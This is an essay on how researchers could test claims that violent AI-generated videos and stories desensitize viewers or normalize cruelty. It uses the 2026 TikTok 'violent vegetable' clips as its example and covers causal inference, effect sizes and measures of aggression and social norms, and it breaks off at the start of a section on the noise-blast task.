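# Measuring Whether AI Outputs Desensitize People or Normalize Cruelty

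## What it means to say that AI outputs normalize violence

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures and video on request, and some of this material is violent or cruel. A common complaint is that people who see enough of it will come to regard violence as ordinary or react less to suffering. The Independent quoted a critic who feared that violent AI videos on YouTube could normalize the behaviour they show. Earlier generations made much the same complaint about dime novels, comic books, television and video games. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could in principle support or undermine it. But it is hard to test because it concerns audiences in general and doesn't specify who will be harmed or when.

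*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot*, a short essay published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology on 10 August 2026, gives a good example. In it, Alessandra Pugnana and two colleagues at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism and online security, describe "AI slop" they saw while monitoring TikTok. AI slop is cheap material, mass-produced with little human input to collect clicks and advertising revenue. In one popular type, fruit and vegetables with faces act out stories of romance and betrayal. The researchers found a violent variant, in a bright, Pixar-like style, whose characters shoot, axe and dismember one another. In one clip a carrot kills a potato with a saw, which the researchers connect with cartel killings. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that "the Carrot State will rise again", which echoes an Islamic State slogan. One account that posts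 such clips has comments including "POTATO SUPREMACY", and its profile refers to Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi terrorist organisation.

From these observations, the authors infer that the clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate", that the genre can gradually desensitize its audience, and that some young users may drift from it towards extremist communities. They do not say how many videos they watched or how they chose them, and they did not study any viewers.

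The inference grew in the retelling. STV News' *AI clips of violent fruits and vegetables on TikTok ‘could radicalise children’* kept a "could" in the headline. Sky News' *Violent AI clips of fruit and veg characters* (2026) had the videos "helping normalise graphic violence", and attributed the claim to the researchers. A week later came Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies in kids* (2026), whose web address has "causes" where the headline has "could cause". Euronews' Arabic edition put the flat "causes" in the headline itself, and in Euronews' German edition slop "weakens" children's mental development and "promotes" violent tendencies. Small details swelled too. Pugnana describes a single post with the Carrot Khalifah, while in the full Euronews story he is "a popular character" who often addresses his army. Even a reference source joined in: the OECD's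 *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization* (2026), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the case as "realized harm rather than just a potential risk". (The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states that such entries do not represent its official views.)

The technology site The Next Web, in *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’*, objected that the document by Pugnana and her colleagues was more modest, and far more uncertain, than its coverage. They had run no experiment or cognitive tests and had no sample of children or control group. They used "brain rot" in its popular sense, for what endless overstimulating video does to people and culture. The Next Web thought the evidence supports saying that a worrying trend exists and deserves proper study.

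The Next Web is right about the evidence, but its description of the essay as conditional throughout is a little generous. The essay states without hedging that the melodrama clips "already normalise exaggerated forms of aggression and emotional violence". It also contains a hedged version of this causal claim, but the headline writers used the stronger one.

### The vocabulary of the claim

If Pugnana's worry is correct, the videos do children a *diffuse harm*, one spread thinly over many people and much time, with no single event or identifiable victim. Car exhaust does the same kind of harm, since traffic makes the air worse but no one can trace a particular cough to a particular commuter. When harm is diffuse, people can easily end up counting exposure instead of damage. ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, studied a related genre, AI-made clips that put jihadist attackers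 into dance videos and football crowds. Its *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) lists 150 such videos on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total, or about 36,000 per video. Those figures measure reach, the number of times an effect could have occurred, but not the size of any effect, which could be zero.

The vegetable case would damage people's standards, whereas exhaust damages their lungs. Damage to standards is a *normative harm*, a change for the worse in what people regard as acceptable, as distinct from injury or distress to a particular person. An office has suffered a normative harm if everyone there has come to see shouting at trainees as ordinary management, even if nobody shouts in a given week.

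*Desensitization* is a weaker emotional or bodily response to violence or suffering after repeated exposure to it. A police investigator interviewed for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* recalled feeling physically sick when first viewing distressing images, but after a few weeks felt almost nothing and would now "happily eat sandwiches while doing it". Two participants in that study were uneasy about the change and wondered whether it was good for them. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* treats a weaker response as sometimes useful, because it lets people carry on with necessary tasks when constant fear would paralyse them. *The Impact of Perceptual Adaptation and Real Exposure to Catastrophic Events* contrasts desensitization with sensitization, in which repeated exposure leaves people quicker to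 detect emotion and more on guard.

*Normalization* is a shift towards seeing an act as common or acceptable. Families who once thought it rude to look at a phone during dinner, and now barely notice, have normalized it. Normalization is a change in belief or judgement, while desensitization is a change in reaction, and either can happen without the other. The investigator with the sandwiches has stopped feeling sick but presumably still thinks the acts in the pictures are crimes. A newcomer to a violent neighbourhood may conclude that fights are common there and still shake at every one.

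Writers on the subject often conflate desensitization and normalization. *The effects of submission and exposure to real-world and virtual violence* moves from normalization to a "desensitized public" within two sentences. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, describes extremists' use of gore as "a desensitization tactic to normalize violence". Desensitization may lead to normalization, but that is a further causal claim, and a study that measured only a weaker response to violence would not have tested it.

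"Normal" can mean frequent or approved, so normalization can involve two kinds of belief. A *descriptive norm* is what a person believes others actually do, and an *injunctive norm* is what a person believes others approve or disapprove of. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation. Most people think others admire donors (the injunctive norm) but know that far fewer sign the register (the descriptive norm). Either belief can be wrong. Both also need a reference group, as *The G-NORM Scale* points out, since a teenager may believe one thing about classmates and another about parents.

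People's beliefs about what others do can conflict with their beliefs about what others approve of. *Normative influence in a time of distrust and polarization* cites experiments by Keizer and colleagues in which people were more willing to break a rule against graffiti when they saw that others had broken it, even with a sign forbidding it in plain view. Similarly, violent AI clips might persuade viewers that many people enjoy cruelty without persuading them that anyone approves of it. "Normalizes violence" could refer to a change in either belief, so researchers have to choose which one to look for.

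### Four claims that are easily mistaken for it

Violent AI output can do harm by other routes, and each needs its own evidence.

Giving instructions is the plainest way an output can contribute to violence. If a chatbot explains how to build a bomb, one capable reader could cause a disaster without anyone's attitudes changing. An evaluator can judge much of the danger from the output alone by asking whether it would help someone who meant to use it, and the carrot with the saw would not.

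Incitement urges a particular user to commit an act. In an essay on "terrorist chatbots", GNET distinguishes using AI to plan attacks or make propaganda from building chatbots to draw individuals into extremism. A chatbot built for that purpose has a target, and investigators can read the conversation. The slop videos mostly lack such a target. ISD found that their makers "do not call for violence" but revel in violence that others have committed. Pugnana and her colleagues blur incitement and normalization when they move from the normalization of cruelty to the recruitment of young users. Recruitment changes a few people a great deal, while normalization changes many people slightly, so a study designed to find one could easily miss the other.

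Distress is nearly the opposite of desensitization. A child who cries at a video of a dismembered strawberry is reacting strongly. If a survey found that such clips upset most children, that would be good evidence of harm and, if anything, a sign that the children were not yet numb. The timing of a measurement matters, since the police staff felt distress first and became numb later.

Finally, AI output can defame or degrade a real person. *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Dupré, 2026) reported that TikTok users were altering real footage so that police officers appear to kiss and grope the women they are arresting. ISD describes mock potato chip advertisements that feature a young man begging for his life before Islamic State executioners killed him at Camp Speicher in Iraq. These videos wrong identifiable people, even if every viewer is disgusted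 and otherwise unchanged. They may also normalize contempt for women or for massacre victims, but that harm is more diffuse, and showing that a video wrongs the person in it does not prove that it has this wider effect.

### The nearest evidence, and the statistics needed to read it

AI-made video is too new to have a long research record. The closest large body of evidence is on violent games, films and television, where psychologists have studied almost the same hypothesis for decades. *Desensitized gamers?* summarises a model by Carnagey and colleagues in which repeatedly playing violent games weakens people's emotional reaction to distressing pictures, which in turn could make them more antisocial and less helpful. Pugnana fears a similar effect from AI clips. According to *Examining correlates of aggression and mediating effect of psychological distress*, most reviews report a strong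 relationship between media violence and aggressive behaviour, but some researchers doubt that the evidence makes such media a risk factor. Two recent papers, *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* and *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing*, have null results (no detectable effect) in their titles.

An imaginary study can illustrate most of the basic statistics needed to follow that dispute. Researchers recruit 200 teenagers. Half watch vegetable gore for twenty minutes, and the other half, the *comparator* group, watch equally bright and silly vegetable clips without the violence. Everyone then looks at photographs of real injuries and rates how unpleasant they are from 0 to 100.

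A coin toss determines which videos each teenager watches. This *random assignment* matters because teenagers who choose to watch gore may already be less squeamish. It spreads such differences roughly evenly across the two groups, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the videos are probably the cause.

Say the comparator group averages 66 and the gore group 62. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much teenagers differ from one another anyway. The standard deviation measures that spread; suppose it is 20. The effect size *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

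*d* = (66 − 62) / 20 = 0.2

If ratings follow the usual bell-shaped spread, a *d* of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen teenager who had watched gore would give a lower rating than one from the other group about 56% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Surveys usually report a correlation, *r*, instead of *d*. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, such as hours of violent video watched per week and ratings of the photographs. For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1. Squaring *r* gives the proportion of variation the two quantities share, which here is 1 per cent. Because surveys don't randomly assign people to watch the videos, a correlation alone can't show whether the videos desensitized viewers or people who were already less sensitive chose to watch them.

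Another 200 teenagers would give a slightly different *d*. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. Researchers normally calculate it so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true value. With 100 teenagers in each group, the interval around 0.2 runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with a moderate numbing effect, no effect, or a slight effect in the other direction. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.11 and 0.29. Comparing intervals resolves many disputes about "contradictory" studies, because two small studies can report different numbers and have intervals that largely overlap.

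A *meta-analysis* combines many studies of one question into a single estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Flaws in the original studies carry over into the estimate. The best-known problem is *publication bias*, the distortion that arises when studies with positive results are published more often than those without. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, using the conventional standard that allows a false positive one time in twenty, on average one of them will find an effect. If only that study is published, a meta-analysis of the published literature will show an effect too.

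A single team can produce the same distortion by recording ratings, heart rate and willingness to help a stranger, then reporting only the measure that came out as hoped. *Preregistration* guards against this. Researchers deposit their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis in a public, dated record before they collect data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. In a *registered report*, the journal also reviews the design and accepts the study before anyone knows the results, which commits it to publishing whether or not the study finds an effect.

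## Turning the claim into a hypothesis that could fail

Preregistration only helps if the hypothesis is specific enough to be proved wrong, and "violent AI videos normalize cruelty" is too vague. If viewers flinch less, a believer can count that as support. If they flinch just as much but joke more about murder, that can count too. If neither happens, the believer can say the effect may take years. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers have to specify which change they expect and when.

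### Five different claims

Take a teenager who has watched violent vegetable clips every day for a month. People who worry about her may have any of these in mind:

1. She feels less when she sees someone suffer.
2. She finds cruelty more acceptable than she used to.
3. She thinks cruelty is more common, or more widely approved of, than she used to think.
4. She acts differently, for instance by hurting someone or walking past someone who needs help.
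5. The norms of her school or town have changed, so that people there, including people who never saw the clips, expect cruelty to pass without objection.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The police investigator with the sandwiches felt less, but presumably did not come to see more cruelty as acceptable. A girl may find cruelty funny and still believe, correctly, that her classmates don't. Or she may privately hate it and believe that they all love it. What she does also depends on opportunity and fear of punishment. A whole school can privately become more tolerant of cruelty while its public norm stays the same, because each pupil thinks the others still disapprove.

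These outcomes diverged in a field experiment on radio in Rwanda that aimed to make violence less normal. Paluck, in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), matched twelve communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear a soap opera about reconciliation, while the other heard one about reproductive health and AIDS. Each month for a year, research assistants played that month's episodes to groups of about 40 adults. By the end, the reconciliation listeners were no more likely to believe the programme's messages. They were, if anything, slightly less likely to agree that marriage across ethnic, regional or religious lines helps to bring peace, though the difference could have been due to chance. Yet fewer of them would tell their own children to marry within the group. Paluck estimates that someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice would have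 had roughly a 40% chance after a year of the programme. The reconciliation listeners also agreed more strongly that people should talk about traumatic experiences, but 83% of both groups said they had already done so.

Paluck concludes that the programme changed perceived norms and behaviour but did little to personal beliefs. Her evidence that these outcomes can change separately is good. It is less clear that she separated personal acceptance from beliefs about other people, because she counts the marriage question as a measure of norms even though it is about what respondents tell their own children. The two groups hardly differed on "There is mistrust in my community", the item most plainly about respondents' neighbours.

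### Writing the effect down

After choosing a claim, researchers need to specify the content, dose, comparator, outcome, population and time span. "Violent AI content" covers both cartoonish images, such as a carrot with a saw, and a photorealistic beating. The dose could be twenty minutes or an hour a day for a year. The outcome has to be something researchers can record, such as a rating or a heart rate. Twelve-year-olds may respond differently from adults who seek out gore. An effect that shows up after ten minutes may be gone within days.

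With these settled, the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

*Y* is the outcome, such as a teenager's rating of the injury photographs in the imaginary study of vegetable gore. *Y*(1) is the rating she would give after watching the violent clips, and *Y*(0) is the rating she would give at the same moment if she had watched the comparator instead. The difference between the two is the effect on her. *E*, for "expectation", means the average over everyone in the population.

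In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) apply this notation to experiments in which the treatment is a piece of text. They note that nobody can observe the effect on an individual, because each person gets only one of the two treatments. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the average effect, because the exposed group's mean estimates the mean of *Y*(1) and the comparator group's mean estimates the mean of *Y*(0). For the vegetable clips, the estimate was 62 − 66 = −4, where the minus sign indicates a weaker reaction in the exposed group.

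An average change of −4 can result from very different situations. Every teenager might drop by 4 points. One in ten might drop by 40 while the rest don't change. Or half might drop by 18 while the other half become more sensitive and rise by 10. Only a small drop in nearly everyone would be the diffuse harm that people usually have in mind. If the whole effect came from a vulnerable tenth, it would make more sense to find and protect them. A hypothesis should therefore specify who is expected to change, so that researchers can estimate the average within groups named in advance.

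### Compared with what?

People in the comparator group always do something, even though the zero in *Y*(0) looks like "nothing". The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, calls the choice of control group critical, partly because it affects what anyone can infer from the trial. Its options include a placebo, no treatment, another dose and a different active treatment. Drug researchers can often make a pill that looks the same without the drug, but researchers studying violent fiction have no equivalent placebo, because removing the violence from a story makes it a different story.

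Suppose a chatbot has written a story in which a gang tortures a prisoner, and researchers want to know how reading it affects people.

They could compare it with a refusal, where the chatbot declines to write the story. This is close to the choice a company faces when deciding whether to allow such requests. But refusals also affect users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate a series of AI responses. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Those refusals were about factual questions, but Nahar and colleagues also cite work by Pasch in which users gave lower ratings to refusals made on ethical grounds.

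A user who receives an ethical refusal also learns that somebody disapproves of the request, which is information about an injunctive norm. If the story's readers end up more tolerant of cruelty than the users whom the chatbot refused, the story may have made its readers more tolerant, or the refusal may have made the other users less tolerant. A company choosing between the two policies might not care which happened, but only the first explanation supports the claim that the story normalizes cruelty.

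Using a non-violent AI story as the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the violence. The same chatbot could write about the same gang and prisoner, at the same length, with an interrogation in which nobody gets hurt. But taking out the torture may also take out the suspense. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such things confounding features, meaning features of a text, such as length, that influence the outcome but aren't the one under study. Feldman and colleagues show that these features can badly bias simple comparisons of texts.

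Statistical adjustment is difficult. If researchers describe each story in great numerical detail and compare only stories with similar descriptions, they will find no matches between violent and nonviolent stories, because the descriptions themselves reveal which stories are violent. If the descriptions are too crude, the researchers will fail to adjust for other differences. Feldman and colleagues first remove information about the treatment (here, violence) from the description and then adjust for what remains, which reduced the error in their simulations. But researchers can't use statistics alone to decide whether suspense is a separate influence to adjust for or part of how violent stories affect people. If torture scenes numb readers because they are suspenseful, adjusting for suspense would remove some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

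Neither of these comparisons can show that AI makes any difference. For that, researchers need a violent story by a human author. If the human and AI stories have the same effect, the problem is violent fiction, and AI matters only to the extent that it produces more of it or brings it to more people. But this comparison also varies more than one thing, because human and AI torture stories probably differ in emotional tone as well as authorship. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote scenarios with an AI that suggested text, and a classifier then tried to tell the human passages from the AI ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 91% of the time on one topic and 94% on the other. The human passages expressed more nervousness and negative emotion, while the AI passages had more nouns and longer words. Some of this difference may arise because co-authors divide the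 work, so it doesn't prove that an AI writing alone would be as flat.

To test the effect of what people believe they are talking to, researchers can keep the system the same and change its label. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Tey and colleagues in which everyone talked to GPT-4, but some participants thought it was an AI and others thought it was a person called Alex. Those who thought they had talked to an AI later judged a stranger's work more harshly (*d* = 0.24). Because all the text came from GPT-4, this result is evidence about the effect of the belief, not about whether AI text affects people differently from text that a person actually wrote.

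A study with four groups, each reading either violent AI stories, mild AI stories, violent human stories or mild human stories, would do better than any single comparison. If violence lowers ratings by 4 points in the AI stories and by 3 in the human ones, the extra effect of violence in AI stories is (−4) − (−3) = −1. Stylistic quirks that affect ratings equally in violent and mild AI stories cancel out.

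### When the unexposed live among the exposed

All of this arithmetic assumes what statisticians call *no interference*, meaning that a person's outcome doesn't depend on what anyone else receives. That is reasonable when strangers rate photographs alone in a laboratory, but not when a study measures norms, which people learn from one another. Without the assumption, each person can have many more than two potential outcomes. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) puts the number at 2ⁿ in a study of *n* people, one for every possible pattern of who gets the treatment. For 200 teenagers, that is about 10⁶⁰ per person.

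In a hypothetical school, pupils estimate, on average, that 20% of their classmates find cruelty funny. Researchers show violent clips to a random half of the pupils, who then start swapping torture jokes in the corridor, where everyone hears them. A month later, the average estimate is 32% among pupils who saw the clips and 30% among those who didn't. The clips have raised the estimate by 10 points even among pupils who never watched them. But comparing the two groups shows an effect of only 2 points, so the researchers may conclude that the clips do almost nothing.

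The usual remedy is to randomize whole groups, or clusters (*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, 2024). Paluck did this with her Rwandan communities. Green, Wilke and Cooper did it with 112 Ugandan villages in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (2020). A campaign on violence against women showed video dramas in randomly chosen villages, and more than 10,000 people attended the campaign.

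Randomizing whole groups measures the total change but not how it spread. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes a two-stage design, due to Hudgens and Halloran, that can separate direct from indirect effects. Researchers first randomly assign schools to different rates of exposure, say none and half, and then randomly choose which pupils within each school see the clips. In the example, the *direct effect* of seeing the clips oneself is 32 − 30 = 2 points, the *indirect effect* of going to school with people who saw them is 30 − 20 = 10, and the *total effect* is 12. To simplify the calculation, researchers commonly assume that only the proportion of exposed pupils matters, not which pupils they are. I expect this assumption to fail in a real school, because one popular boy who likes gore may influence other pupils more than ten quiet boys do.

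Comparing individuals can also miss an effect if nearly everyone has already seen the material. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) explains the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's argument that if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, comparing its members would not reveal that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers would have to compare that population with another in which people smoked less. Similarly, if violent AI clips reached every teenager in a country about equally, a survey of those teenagers could find no relation between viewing and attitudes even if the clips had changed everyone's attitudes.

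### A collective claim that could fail

Claims about whole communities are the hardest to refute, since almost any change in society after 2022 can be blamed on AI. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual paper, tries to avoid this problem for a claim about language. It proposes a process called *recursive semantic normalization*, in which people adopt wording that an AI produced, reuse it and build it into institutions, until it shapes the language that everyone else draws on. The paper doesn't discuss violence, but it addresses the same problem of a slow, collective change with many possible causes.

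They measure the machine's contribution against a *counterfactual baseline*, the language a community would have had if nobody had taken up AI wording. The contribution is again *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but for a community instead of a person. Exposure alone doesn't count as taking up the wording, because people may ignore what they read. To tell whether wording has become a norm and not just common, they look for three signs: people correct those who deviate from it, people expect it of one another, and institutions write it into their rules or templates.

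They also list results that would count against them. The change might affect only vocabulary. It might appear equally in places with little AI use, or begin before AI arrived. The new wording might not persist beyond the occasions when an AI produced it, or it might become common without any of the three signs of a norm.

Most of this also applies to cruelty. If torture jokes spread just as fast in schools where hardly anyone watches AI clips, the clips do not explain the spread. If the jokes are common but pupils still tell the jokers to stop, cruelty has become frequent without becoming accepted. Pupils mocking the person who objects would be the sign that the norm has changed.

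Two gaps remain. Liapis and Panagopoulos require uptake and persistence to be "non-negligible" but give no number, so a defender could always reply that uptake wasn't yet high enough. They also allow for cases in which AI keeps existing language going, where a comparison with the baseline would show no change, and they ask for separate evidence of where the wording came from. That is sensible for a theory of language, but someone who says that AI makes cruelty *more* normal can't use this allowance, because no change would refute the claim. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose a plan for research and report no systematic evidence yet on whether AI wording has become a norm anywhere.

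### When is a weaker response a harm?

Even a perfect experiment showing that desensitized people react less would not show that they are worse off. A surgeon who reacted to blood as most people do would be a danger to patients. Exposure therapy aims to weaken a reaction, for example by having someone who fears dogs spend time near them until the fear subsides.

Someone who was terrified by her first horror film and is bored by her fiftieth may just have learned how horror films work. If she would still rush to help a bleeding stranger, it's hard to see what she has lost other than some enjoyment of the films. So if we find only that people react less to violent AI stories after reading many of them, we learn very little about how they would react to real suffering.

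The harm that people usually fear depends on three other conditions, each of which researchers can test. The weaker response must extend to real suffering, and it must last longer than the session. The lost feeling must also have served a purpose, such as prompting people to help or holding them back from cruelty, that nothing else now serves. Without that feeling, surgeons still have training and professional duties to make them act, but a passer-by may have nothing else.

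Some people will say that this standard is too demanding, because a person who can watch a massacre unmoved has become worse even if she still behaves well. Two participants in the police study seemed to feel something like this about themselves. I think the view is respectable, but it is about character, so no measurement of conduct could refute it. Anyone who relies on it should say so, without also implying that the viewers are becoming dangerous.

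A change in norms is not always harmful. Paluck's soap opera was designed to change norms, and few people would call its success a harm. The change can also correct a mistaken belief about other people. If a girl thought nobody enjoyed gore and learns from the clips that many people do, she is better informed. The change is harmful if her new belief is false, or if it leads her to go along with cruelty she would otherwise have resisted.

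### A worked example

The claim that torture role-play with a chatbot makes cruelty seem normal could mean that players accept cruelty more, that they think others accept it more, or that a community's norms have changed. None of these is about feelings, so a study of heart rates wouldn't test the claim.

Suppose the population is adults who already use chatbots for interactive fiction. Over two weeks, one group plays ten twenty-minute scenes in which they torture a prisoner for information. The comparison group uses the same chatbot to play ten equally tense scenes in which they get the information by trickery. The researchers measure both groups a month later. They have decided beforehand that a rise of less than 3 points on a 100-point scale would be too small to matter.

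*Personal acceptance.* The torture group will rate the torture of real prisoners as more acceptable than the comparator group does, by at least 3 points on average. The hypothesis fails if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below 3, as it would if the interval ran from −1 to 2. An interval from −2 to 7 includes zero but also values above 3, so the study would be too imprecise to show whether the hypothesis is true.

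*Beliefs about others.* The torture group's estimate of the percentage of adults who approve of torturing prisoners will be at least 3 percentage points higher. Again, an interval entirely below 3 refutes the hypothesis. It could survive even if the one about personal acceptance fails, since players might keep their own views but come to think that more people approve of torture. Comparing their estimates with an opinion poll would show whether they had become more or less accurate.

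Testing for a change in community norms requires whole communities, such as online servers where people share their role-play. Researchers would randomly assign some servers to be torture servers, where a random half of the members would get access to the torture scenes and the rest would get the trickery scenes. On the other servers, everyone would get the trickery scenes. The prediction is that members *without* access on the torture servers will object less often when somebody mocks a real torture victim than members of the trickery-only servers do. The researchers would set the smallest drop that matters, say 3 percentage points. If the confidence interval rules out a drop that large, the hypothesis fails, even if the members with access have changed a lot.

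A failed prediction would refute only the version of the claim the researchers wrote down. A study of ten scenes over two weeks can't show what five years of daily play would do. But someone who still believes in the five-year effect would have to state it as a new hypothesis, with its own dose, comparator and conditions for failure.

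## Choosing a measure of desensitization or norm change

Researchers need a numerical measure to test any of the five claims. They have tried measures ranging from brain scans to the amount of hot sauce a participant gives another person to eat. Each measure suits only one or two of the claims.

### Skin, heart and brain

Researchers often start by measuring physical responses to test whether people have become desensitized. To record skin conductance, they tape two electrodes to a person's fingers and pass a tiny current between them, which rises as the sweat glands become active. A finger clip measures heart rate. The person looks at violent and neutral pictures, and the researchers subtract the response to the neutral ones from the response to the violent ones. If this difference is smaller in people who have watched gore for weeks than in a comparison group, the gore viewers' bodies are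 reacting less to violence.

These readings are hard to fake, but they show how strongly someone reacts, not what she feels. A teenager who enjoys watching a beating may sweat as much as one who can hardly bear it. If gore taught a teenager to enjoy violence, which most parents would consider worse than numbness, her skin conductance might not change at all. Heart rate is even harder to interpret because it tends to slow for a few seconds when people look at something unpleasant and rise when they are angry.

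Brain scans come closer to measuring a response to another person's pain. In *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. An arrow showed whether the next electric stimulus would go to the volunteer or to another man, who was working with the researchers, and whether it would hurt. The researchers compared brain activity when the other man received a painful stimulus with activity when he received a painless one, focusing on the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, two regions that also respond to a person's own pain. Scalp electrodes are cheaper. They measure a voltage change called the P3, which occurs roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appears and is usually larger if the picture shows someone in pain.

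Like sweat and heart rate, these signals are evidence only about whether people feel less. Their main weakness is that they also respond to things other than suffering, including anything surprising or important, so a weaker signal could mean less attention instead of less sympathy. Scanner readings can also be unstable. The editors who assessed the scanner experiment noted problems with test-retest reliability, which is how similar people's scores are when researchers measure them twice.

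### Asking people what they feel and accept

The volunteers in the scanner also answered two questions on scales from 0 to 100: "How painful for the other?" and "How unpleasant for yourself?" Only the second measures their own feeling, which matters because a desensitized person might recognise pain as well as before but mind it less. Ratings are easy to collect and respond clearly to violence. The volunteers rated violent pictures about 74 points more unpleasant than neutral ones.

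But a rating can change when the feeling hasn't. Someone who rated a photograph of a broken arm 80 before a month of viewing gore may rate it 60 afterwards, even if it disgusts her just as much, because she has now seen worse and reserves the top of the scale for that.

Questions about acceptability test whether people find cruelty more acceptable. Participants read short descriptions of acts, such as a guard keeping a prisoner awake for three nights, and rate how acceptable each one is. Researchers need to include borderline acts, because if almost everyone already gives an act the lowest rating, people can become a little more tolerant of it without changing their answer.

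The main weakness of self-report is that people know which answers sound decent. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* gives two reasons to distrust self-reports of aggression: it is socially undesirable, and people often lack insight into how aggressive they are. Poor insight is probably less of a problem with opinions about torture, but the wish to look decent must be at least as strong.

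### Paying people to match others' answers

Researchers can ask people directly what they think others approve of. Economists prefer to add a financial incentive. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, by Krupka and Weber, introduced a method in which participants rate how socially appropriate an act is and earn money for giving the same answer as other participants.

Suppose ten pupils at a school where violent clips are popular read about a boy who posts a joke about a real torture victim in the class chat. Each pupil rates this as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, and anyone who picks the most common answer wins £2. One pupil, Mia, thinks the joke is vile and would say "very inappropriate" if asked for her own opinion. But she expects most of her classmates to say "somewhat inappropriate", so that answer gives her the best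 chance of winning. The money gives her a reason to report the norm as she sees it rather than her own view.

Two pupils choose "very inappropriate", five "somewhat inappropriate", two "somewhat appropriate" and one "very appropriate". To turn such answers into a score, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, coded the four options as −1, −0.3, 0.3 and 1. The average is

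(2 × −1 + 5 × −0.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 1) / 10 = −0.19

At a similar school where hardly anyone has seen the clips, six pupils choose "very inappropriate", three "somewhat inappropriate" and one "somewhat appropriate", for an average of −0.66. Pupils at both schools expect disapproval, but they expect much less of it at the first. (With only ten pupils in each, the gap could easily be chance.)

The method measures an injunctive norm, so it bears on the claim that people have come to think cruelty is more widely approved of. Researchers can also use it to test whether a community's norms have changed, by comparing averages across whole schools or towns. To measure descriptive norms, they can ask respondents what percentage of their classmates laugh at such jokes, and pay them based on how closely their answers match the results of an anonymous survey.

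Krupka and Weber tried their method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. In the usual version, the dictator has $10 and can give some away. In another, both players start with $5, and the dictator can also take from the stranger. Giving $4 in the first version and taking $1 in the second both leave the dictator with $6 and the stranger with $4, yet people rated taking as less appropriate. Their ratings also helped predict what other participants did with real money. Krupka and Weber estimate that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of inappropriate. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found stable norms whether they asked dictators, recipients or people with no stake in the game.

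Huffman and colleagues replicated the difference between giving and taking with 751 Americans, but about half of the people using Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first. Payment made no detectable difference to the answers. In the simplest version, people rated how socially appropriate each act was, without trying to match other people's answers or earn a bonus. Those ratings best predicted the choices in Krupka and Weber's original data.

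A study of cruelty should probably still use the matching game, and check that participants understand it, rather than simply asking for ratings. Huffman and colleagues warn that unpaid ratings may be more affected by participants' wish to look good when a norm is controversial, and cruelty is a more sensitive subject than sharing $10.

The study should also have all participants try to match the same people, such as pupils at the school who aren't taking part. If people who have just watched gore have to match others who have just watched gore, they may report what they expect of that unusual group and not of their classmates. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) has already adapted this matching method to AI, using it to measure norms for language models that act on someone's behalf.

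### Helping and hurting strangers

Testing the claim that people act differently requires a measure of behaviour. In the Tangram Help/Hurt Task, a participant chooses 11 of 30 puzzles, some easy and some difficult, for a stranger who can win a prize by solving them. Choosing easy puzzles counts as helping, and choosing difficult ones counts as hurting. Saleem et al. (2017) report five studies in which scores on the task were associated with helpful and aggressive personality traits and changed after prompts known to encourage helpful or aggressive behaviour.

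The main weakness is that the choice of puzzles is ambiguous. *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) points out that a participant may assign hard puzzles because she thinks people should earn their prizes. It defines aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, so her choice wouldn't count as aggression.

Other tasks measure only harm. Participants decide how long a stranger must keep a hand in ice water, or how much hot sauce someone who dislikes spicy food must eat. The stranger usually doesn't exist, and no one is harmed. The most widely used of these tasks involves noise, and its history shows how much the results depend on the way researchers score it.

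### The noise-blast task

In 1967 Taylor had participants play a reaction-time game in which they believed the winner of each round gave the loser an electric shock. Later researchers replaced the shocks with noise, which is easier to use and raises fewer ethical problems. The result, the Competitive Reaction Time Task, is now the most common behavioural measure of aggression.

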